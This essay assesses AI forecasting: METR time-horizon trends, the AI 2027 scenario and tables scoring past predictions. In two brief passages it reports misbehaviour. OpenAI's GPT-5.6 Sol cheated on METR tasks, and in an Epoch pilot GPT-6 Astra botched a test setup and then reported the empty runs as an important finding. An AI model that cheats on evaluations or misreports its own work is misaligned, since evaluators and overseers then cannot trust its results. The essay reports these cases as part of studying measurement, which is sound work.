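Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that if this trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 110 minutes takes log₂(167 × 60 / 110) ≈ 6.5 doublings. At seven months each, that is about 46 months, which gives early 2029. With a doubling every four months, the date would be mid-2027.

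The table starts from o3's release in April 2025 and compares both rates with METR's later measurements. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.8 hours | 6.5 hours | About 5 hours |
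| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.8 hours | 9.8 hours | About 12 hours |

The seven-month trend was slightly too high for GPT-5 and much too low for Opus 4.6. It implied that the horizon would not reach 12 hours until November 2026, nine months after Opus 4.6 came out.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar forecast with more information and was also too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

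### A forecast plateau

In February 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that METR's data fitted an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, and would soon level off. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says these models effectively debunked the preprint "in real time".

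Release dates alone don't support that conclusion, because they don't measure a model's horizon. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, one of the two models, about two weeks later, and the low end of its range was barely above Opus 4.5's five hours. Stronger evidence against a near plateau came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

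The preprint also had a mathematical problem. On the standard S-curve with a ceiling of K hours, growth at a horizon of h hours is slower than exponential by a fraction h/K. At a horizon of five hours, growth is 5% slower if the ceiling is 100 hours and 0.5% slower if it is 1,000 hours. Data as noisy as METR's can't distinguish the two. METR rejects S-curves because tiny changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, the data don't rule out a plateau at some much longer horizon.

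### Whether reasoning models bent the trend

In early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring a jump, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that no very large jump had come, though progress had sped up. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run.

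METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, equivalent to the horizon growing 3.6-fold each year. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, or 6.9-fold growth each year.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which provides a second test, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale so forecasters can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024, so reasoning models probably did not start the acceleration, though they may have sustained it. The date when the acceleration began is uncertain by some months.

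Growth in the index may have sped up again since then. METR spent several months studying Anthropic from the inside and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. The result deserves some caution because it concerns one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

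Reasoning models and agents sped up progress, but none of them produced what AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.6 delivered 19 months of progress at the old rate in 9.7 months, a gain of 0.8 years. Even if its true horizon was 66 hours, the gain was only 2.2 years.

Measurement has become the larger problem. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these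 capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Three dated scenarios

A scenario describes events year by year, so readers can check many small predictions before the large ones come due.

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He extended the current paradigm, expecting language models to become popular chatbots and then assistants. For 2024 he predicted that companies would refine their models instead of training much larger ones, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Both predictions were close. He expected AI to match expert players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of an online league in 2022. He was less accurate about politics, predicting that propaganda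 and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, extrapolated more aggressively in "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He judged that AI had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Computing power for training was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together they would increase effective computing power tenfold each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also expected large gains from turning chatbots into agents. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, which is still a year away. The essay's clearest miss is its forecast that openly available models would become less competitive. DeepSeek published R1 seven months later, and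 Chinese companies have kept open models within months of the best closed ones.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of claim. Its scenario extends existing trends up to early 2027. The rest is a jump argument, in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and then speeds up its own development so much that superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, follows within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues' single most likely date was 2027, and their median dates were somewhat later.

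The first grading came from an outsider. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that in autumn 2025 progress was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario's own writers were harder on themselves. AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on time. Some of the details are instructive:

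- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that its writers had published, which contained an error.

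Weighting each prediction equally raises the overall figure to 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group estimated that the takeoff would begin in mid-2028.

The scenario predicted that AI would speed up progress in AI software 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The graders had judged progress on this measure to be behind schedule, but by November 2026 METR had found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes as several months ahead of the scenario. The two figures measure slightly different things. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence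 within a year. This extrapolation uses a trend to forecast a sudden jump, and it depends on compounding that nobody has yet observed for long.

### Those who expected to need new ideas

LeCun, who expected a new paradigm, said at Davos in January 2025 that the current kind of language model had three to five years left, after which nobody sensible would make one the central part of an AI system. Besides his complaint about imitation, Sutton objected that a language model stops learning once its training ends, whereas an animal learns from everything it does.

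Sutskever argued in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research had begun. His main evidence was that models scored extremely well on tests but failed in odd ways in use, which suggested to him that they generalise much worse than people. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said that agents able to work like an employee would take about a decade because current agents lacked lasting memory and dependable computer skills. He expected researchers to solve these problems and did not say that the paradigm would fail. FutureSearch (2025) quotes his answer to a question about the bottlenecks: "Actually making it work." FutureSearch had contributed to *AI 2027* and had expected superhuman programmers to take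 about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors forecast.

Progress in programming soon surprised Karpathy too. He wrote in January 2026 that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. This doesn't refute his ten-year forecast, because a programmer who delegates code still decides what to build and checks the result.

### Real work and checkable work

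Epoch AI tested the employee standard by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these empty runs as an important finding about those models.

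A second round in November covered newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which suggests that the index is a poor guide to this kind of work. In research, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work. The overall index score also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone.

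The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and its staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing every remaining task even as they improve.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially in METR's November update. It also reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. In their own test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research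 papers written by agents. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly.

Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from index scores rather than measuring them. He also acknowledges the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If 15% are, 80% success overall requires 94% on the rest. On the curve with β = 1, that shortens the horizon by a factor of four, from h/4 to h/16. Impossible requests could therefore explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

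The gap is what one would expect from training that needs automatic checking, and it supports Sutskever's observation that test scores overstate how well models generalise. It is weaker evidence that only a new paradigm can close the gap. In mathematics, models went from solving school contest problems to solving famous open problems within about a year, and those proofs required choices that no checker could grade along the way. To tell whether the limit is permanent or temporary, forecasters would need to track progress on open-ended work over time, and Epoch AI's and METR's tests of such work are too new to show a trend.

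### The scores

| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: chatbots, then assistants, by 2026 | Paradigm extrapolation | About zero, but −3 years for Diplomacy | Largely | Moderate |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI researchers' work by 2027 | Trend and paradigm extrapolation | Open | So far yes | Moderate |
| Sutskever, 2024: pre-training will end | Limits argument | No date | Partly: growth slowed, but progress did not | Moderate |
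| LeCun, January 2025: language models no longer central in three to five years | New-paradigm argument | Open | Open | Moderate |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025: horizon doubles every seven months | Trend extrapolation | −0.8 years for 12 hours | None needed | Good |
| Todd, March 2025: four sources of progress last until 2028 | Paradigm extrapolation | Open | So far yes | Moderate |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: superhuman programmer in March 2027 | Paradigm extrapolation | Open | So far yes | Good |
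| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: superintelligence within the same year | Jump argument | Open | Open | Moderate |
| Sutton, 2025: models must learn from experience | New-paradigm argument | No date | Open | Poor |
| Karpathy, October 2025: employee-like agents in about ten years | Paradigm extrapolation | Open | Open | Moderate |
| Sutskever, November 2025: human-like learning in 5 to 20 years, after new ideas | New-paradigm argument | Open | Open | Poor |
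| Pennsylvania researchers, February 2026: horizons near a plateau | Trend extrapolation with an S-curve | Wrong within three months | No | Moderate |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | Trend extrapolation | Probably too late by some months | None needed | Good |

Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. As with the olympiad forecasts, a forecaster biased towards fast progress would have scored well.

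## How the styles compare across the cases

The eight cases contain about ninety scored forecasts, enough that selective quotation could make any style look good or bad. The table below lists the main forecasts. "Limits" means a claim that a method will fall short, without an argument for a different kind of method. "Guess" means a date or probability given without stated reasoning about method or trend. A negative timing error means that the event happened earlier than forecast.

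| Forecaster and year | Style | Milestone or claim | Forecast | Outcome | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986 | Trend | Computer beats chess champion | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years | Yes |
| Moravec, 1988 | Trend | Human-level AI | About 2010 | Not yet | More than 16 years | No |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Trend | Computer beats chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | −1 year | None needed |
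| Moravec, 1998 | Trend | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 | 2020s | 2020s, roughly | About zero | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Trend | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 | 2023 | Not yet | More than 3 years | No |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Trend | Program passes best Go players | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year | None needed |
| Hanson, 2012 | Trend | Human-level AI | After 2112 | Open | Open | Doubtful |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Trend | Program beats Go champion | About 2024 | 2016 | −8 years | None needed |
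| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Trend | 12-hour time horizon | November 2026 | February 2026 | −0.8 years | None needed |
| Cotra, 2020 | Trend and paradigm | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 | Open | Open | Partly, so far |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Paradigm | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years | Partly |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Paradigm | Computer proves important theorem | 1967 | 1996, on a lenient reading | 29 years | Yes, on the same reading |
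| Simon, 1960 | Paradigm | Machines can do any work | 1980 | Not yet | More than 46 years | No |
| Levy, 1978 | Paradigm | Computer is chess champion | 1988–1998 | 1997 | 4 years | Yes |
| Fifth Generation planners, 1981 | Paradigm | Intelligent computers | 1991 | 2022, if ChatGPT counts | 31 years | No |
| John McDermott, 1984 | Paradigm | Many more expert systems in use | A few years | By 1988 | About zero | Yes |
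| Lenat, plan recalled in 1995 | Paradigm | Program learns by reading | Mid-1990s | About 2020 | About 25 years | No |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Paradigm | Computer beats chess champion | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years | Yes |
| Branwen, 2020 | Paradigm | Larger networks gain new abilities | No date | They did | None | Yes up to GPT-4 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Paradigm | Chatbots, then assistants | By 2026 | On time | About zero | Largely |
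| Steinhardt, 2022 | Paradigm | MATH and MMLU scores | June 2023 | Close | About zero | Mostly |
| Shannon, 1961 | New paradigm | Patterns and translation may need functions spread over many parts | No date | Neural networks did both | None | Largely |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | New paradigm | Language and patterns need a non-digital machine | No date | Digital neural networks did both | None | Half |
| Connectionists, 1986 | New paradigm | Networks learn what others write as rules | No date | Dominant after 2012 | None | Yes |
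| Brooks, late 1980s | New paradigm | Reasoning is simple once machines sense and act | No date | Language came from text | None | No |
| Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006 | New paradigm | Conditions for deep networks are met | 2006 | 2012 | 6 years | Mostly |
| LeCun and Bengio, 2007 | New paradigm | AI needs deep networks, not kernel methods | No date | Dominant after 2012 | None | Yes |
| Hanson, 2008 | New paradigm | Brain emulations slightly likelier to come first | No date | Open | None | Probably not |
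| Legg, 2011 | New paradigm | General learned system | End of 2019 | 2022, if Gato counts | 3 years | Yes |
| Marcus, 2020 | New paradigm | GPT-2's failures call for other approaches | No date | Successors fixed most | None | No, for most |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | New paradigm | 40% on MATH needs new algorithms | No date | 50% in 2022 | None | Right about size only |
| LeCun, January 2022 | New paradigm | Text never teaches that objects move with a table | Never | 2023 | None | No |
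| Chollet, June 2024 | New paradigm | Larger language models will not solve ARC | No date | o3 did well in December 2024 | None | Right about size, otherwise doubtful |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Limits | Deeper networks are sterile | No date | Researchers trained them by 1986 | None | No |
| Hyatt, 1993 | Limits | Computer beats chess champion | 2010–2020 | 1997 | −18 years | No |
| Levy, before 2016 | Limits | Program reaches Go champion's level | About 2035 | 2016 | −19 years | No |
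| Good, 1962 | Jump | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not yet | More than 48 years | Not yet tested |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Jump | Self-improving AI | 2020 | Not yet | More than 6 years | Not yet tested |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Jump | One AI leaves the rest behind within weeks | No date | Open | None | Not yet tested |
| 43 programmers and players, 1989 | Guess | Computer beats chess champion | About 2000 | 1997 | −3 years | None stated |
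| Hypermind, 2021 | Guess | 52% on MATH | June 2025 | Nearly reached in June 2022 | About −3 years | None stated |
| Christiano, 2021 | Guess | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | Happened | Brier 0.85 | None stated |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Guess | Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | Happened | Brier 0.71 | None stated |

### Whether the method would get there

Forecasts that extended the dominant method were mostly right when the task was narrow and success was easy to define. Search won at chess, a deduction program solved the Robbins problem, and expert systems spread through industry. But hand-written rules did not produce the machine that Simon expected to do any job, the computer that the Japanese planners expected to converse, or the program that Lenat expected to learn by reading.

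Part of the mistake was treating success at one narrow task as evidence of general ability. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the first AI researchers thought understanding chess would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour. Neural networks have carried over between tasks far better than hand-written rules did, and the forecasts that extrapolated from them after 2020 have mostly held up.

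The table gives little support to the common view that critics see a method's limits clearly and go wrong only about its replacement. In eleven of its forecasts, a critic argued that a method would fail at a task, or at least take much longer to succeed. Four were right: Shannon, Dreyfus and the connectionists about hand-written rules, and LeCun and Bengio about kernel methods. Five were wrong: Minsky and Papert, Hyatt, Levy on Go, Marcus, and LeCun in 2022. The other two, Hendrycks and Chollet, were right that size alone would not be enough, but language models with better training soon passed the tests they had in mind.

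The eleven forecasts are also less independent than they look. Three of the four correct ones were about the failure of hand-written rules, and four of the five wrong ones underestimated neural networks or chess search. They suggest that critics of hand-written rules had a good case, but not that critics in general are good at judging a method's limits.

### Dates

At first sight, the trend extrapolations were much more accurate about timing. Their median error was about two years, based on the eight with a known error or a known minimum error. The median for the ten dated paradigm extrapolations was about fifteen years.

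The gap shrinks under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast's horizon. Of the seven trend extrapolations that can be settled, three pass (43%), as do four of the ten paradigm extrapolations (40%). Kurzweil's hardware forecast still has until 2029, though at the present pace it will fail. The two styles therefore succeeded about equally often and differed mainly in how far off their failures were, with failed paradigm extrapolations typically decades too early.

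Even that difference depends a lot on when the forecasts were made. Nobody in 1957 had a curve of computer chess ratings to extend, and the paradigm extrapolations that missed by 25 years or more were all made before 1986. The closest to a fair comparison is from 1990, when Kurzweil extended the rating curve and missed by one year, while Hsu's team extended their own engineering plans and missed by five. But the 43 people who guessed in 1989 missed by only three years, as did Levy with his graph.

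Trend extrapolation did best when the milestone was a point on the measured curve. A chess champion has a rating, so Levy and Kurzweil could read off the year programs would reach it. In 1988 Moravec had an equally good curve for computing power, but he had to guess which point on it corresponded to human-level AI, and that guess made his date wrong.

Only two new-paradigm arguments in the table came with a date that has passed, so they barely figure in this comparison. Both dates were several years too early. Supporters of new ideas sometimes gave very wide ranges. According to Muehlhauser, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range that would fit almost any outcome.

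Two of the arguments for an abrupt jump gave dates, and both jumps are overdue, Good's by more than 48 years and Yudkowsky's by more than 6. The delays are evidence against those dates but little evidence about whether an abrupt rise will come later.

### What came next

In eleven of the forecasts, someone named or described a successor to the dominant method. Five were right or largely right: those of Shannon, the connectionists, Hinton and Salakhutdinov, LeCun and Bengio, and Legg. Dreyfus was half right, because networks loosely modelled on the brain succeeded but ran on digital computers. People still dispute whether today's systems are the hybrids that Marcus wanted or the guided search that Chollet described. Brooks's robots did not lead to language, brain emulations have not arrived, and LeCun's world models learned from video have played no part in the main results so far.

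Predictions of a replacement were right in five cases out of eleven, which is no worse than the critics' four out of eleven on limits. But all five backed roughly the same approach, and people remember them because it won. Many researchers must have backed replacements that nobody now writes about, so the true success rate is probably much lower.

### Counting deep learning and reasoning models both ways

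These scores partly depend on what counts as a new paradigm. Deep learning displaced the leading methods but revived neural networks from the 1980s, and reasoning models are language models trained with much more reinforcement learning. The table below shows how the affected forecasts score if each development is counted as a new paradigm, and if it is counted as an extension of an earlier one.

| Forecast | If the change continued an existing method | If it was a new paradigm |
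|---|---|---|
| **Deep learning** | | |
| LeCun and Bengio, 2007: deep networks will replace kernel methods | Right, as a paradigm extrapolation | Right, as a new-paradigm argument |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: about ten insights are missing | No support | Some support |
| Hanson, 2011: success comes from old methods on cheaper hardware | Right | Right about hardware only |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| Branwen, 2020: larger networks gain new abilities | Right so far, with added training | Right up to GPT-4 |
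| Marcus, 2020: other approaches are needed | Wrong | Partly right, but most of his examples fell earlier |
| LeCun, 2023: errors build up in long answers | Wrong | Right about models that answer at once |
| Chollet, June 2024: larger language models will not solve ARC | Wrong about language models | Right |
| Sutskever, 2024: pre-training will end | Partly right | Mostly right |

The timing errors remain errors whatever the methods are called, because the labels don't change the year in which a computer won at chess or passed a mathematics test. Hand-written rules still failed at everyday language. The verdicts on Hendrycks's claim about MATH and LeCun's about the table don't change either, since results from models without long reasoning had already settled both.

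The result on successors does not hold if deep learning continued an older method. In that case, Hinton and Salakhutdinov, LeCun and Bengio, and Legg were extending that method, and only Shannon and the connectionists, two out of eight, would have correctly foreseen a new paradigm. The verdict on the recent debate about language models also depends on how reasoning models are classified. Chollet was right within six months if they are a new paradigm, but if they are a continuation, nobody in the table who called for a new paradigm after 2020 has yet been clearly right.

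### How common large jumps are

Hand-picked forecasts can't show how often technology jumps, so AI Impacts looked at other technologies. Its researchers collected about ninety suggested cases from acquaintances, online questions, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They turned some of these into measurable trends, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and called it a robust discontinuity if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

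AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 38 trends, but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events each produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
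- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained such a jump. This is roughly an upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. The bound is only approximate because some of the records were short and may have missed jumps outside the period they covered.

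AI Impacts puts the rate of robust jumps, each worth a century of progress, at about one per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a field as old as AI would have about a 7% chance of one. But the rate could easily be too low for a modern technology, even though the researchers chose jumpy trends, which raises it. Some of the records go back thousands of years, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the long early stretches pull the average down.

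The results also depend on which curve one expects to continue. For the cargo capacity of Royal Navy ships, the researchers found eleven discontinuities when they assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when they assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the record did not yet reflect. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed ocean liners would average in 1909. It could not cross an ocean, so it had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. By 1919 aeroplanes had the range and were about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, though it would have surprised anyone who followed only the record.

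Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, were about AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. This may be only weak reassurance, because ten years is a very long time at the pace of recent AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, ten years contain 120 / 7 ≈ 17 doublings, or about 145,000-fold growth. A ten-year jump would therefore take AI from a two-hour task to one that takes a person about 145 working years. A two-year jump would take it to a task of about 22 hours, which could matter a great deal to programmers and their employers, but AI Impacts would not call that jump substantial.

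A sudden rise in spending could also fall below the threshold. If a secret project had used 10,000 times as much computing power as any rival, the jump would have equaled only 6.6 years of progress at the 2012 to 2020 rate of doubling every six months.

The threshold also doesn't capture changes in growth rate. Grace counted a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The change in growth rate can matter more than the jump that comes with it. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 380-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, even if no new model jumps above the trend.

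### Collections of dated forecasts

Before looking at any forecasts of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala expected them to be poor. According to research on expertise, people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and get quick feedback. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and many forecasters would have retired or died before anyone could check their forecasts.

Experts made 62 of the 95 dated forecasts and non-experts made 33, and the two groups' forecasts were hard to tell apart. The "Maes–Garreau law", a joke that people predict AI just in time to save them from death, fit the forecasts poorly. Only 12 of the 55 that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were much like the rest, with similarly varied time horizons.

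This is good evidence that expertise had little effect on the dates people chose. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because most of the 95 dates had not yet arrived. Even someone who always predicts "twenty years" may turn out to have been roughly correct in 2010.

Another problem, which Muehlhauser raised, is that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection of 65 came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was behind the original collection, had also created the website that published most of the interviews, and one of the futurists, Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. If the collectors had known other people, they might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser therefore advised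 against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates. The same problem applies to Armstrong and Sotala's cluster of forecasts about twenty years ahead, which may have arisen partly because the forecasters were friends who had read each other's work.

### How researchers' dates moved

Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone who published at certain conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares three AI Impacts surveys, the last with 2,778 respondents. The surveys included separate questions about when machines could do every task, and when they could do every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

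| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT. Answers to the questions about tasks and occupations were always more than sixty years apart, even though the questions describe nearly the same event. Wording also mattered in another way. In 2023, people who named the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years ahead, while the probabilities other people gave for set years implied 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and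 combining the curves requires several judgment calls.

The surveys also covered smaller milestones, which people can already check. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023. The 2016 respondents had done well, with six dates too early and six too late. They had predicted the right year, 2023, for AI to write a good high-school history essay. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted, and some had arrived before the survey. They expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

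Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years away that sounded reasonable, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, whatever year it was. Their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if they had all done this, and not at all if they had all kept their original dates. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. But the dates for mathematics moved earlier, from 2051 to 2027 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition and from 2066 to 2037 for proving theorems worthy of top journals.

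In 2025, experts still disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave 30%. In November 2026, Claude produced a computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with guidance from a mathematician. If that counts as AI solving the problem, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49.

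Dates extrapolated from researchers' impressions were equally unstable. Hanson's 2012 poll of experts implied that human-level AI was at least a century away. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, the median projection for a respondent's own area was 19 years. The choice of model affects the date even more. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which the median date for human-level or transformative AI was 2052 in Cotra's biological anchors model and after 3000 in a model that counted the insights still missing.

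Short-range forecasts of measured quantities have been steadier. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that opened in November 2024, when many commentators thought progress was slowing. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were therefore most accurate about quantities with a recent trend they could look up, although they underestimated revenue growth even though it also had such a trend.

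### Why curves outlast their causes

Forecasters who extended a curve were sometimes right even though the method behind it reached its limits. One explanation comes from Kurzweil's account of computer hardware, which others have since applied to AI. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it approaches its limits. If a new method starts to improve as the old one levels off, the S-curves can combine to look like one smooth exponential.

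On this account, a critic can be right that a method is slowing but wrong to conclude that progress will slow too. Those who said in late 2024 that pre-training was slowing were largely correct, but reinforcement learning was already taking over as a source of improvement. An obstacle is also easier to see than a way around it, which may not exist yet. And when one approach slows, the researchers and investors behind it have good reason to try another. Shannon described a related mistake in a 1963 remark quoted by Muehlhauser. He said that people who extend past trends end up "predicting faster railroad trains" and overlook the aeroplane.

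The main objection is that this account doesn't specify how long the flat stretches last. Suppose each method brings a tenfold improvement over five years and then stops. If the next method is always ready, performance improves 10,000-fold in twenty years. If each new method arrives five years late, it improves only a hundredfold. Both histories are stacks of S-curves, so the theory is consistent with either and can't predict which will happen.

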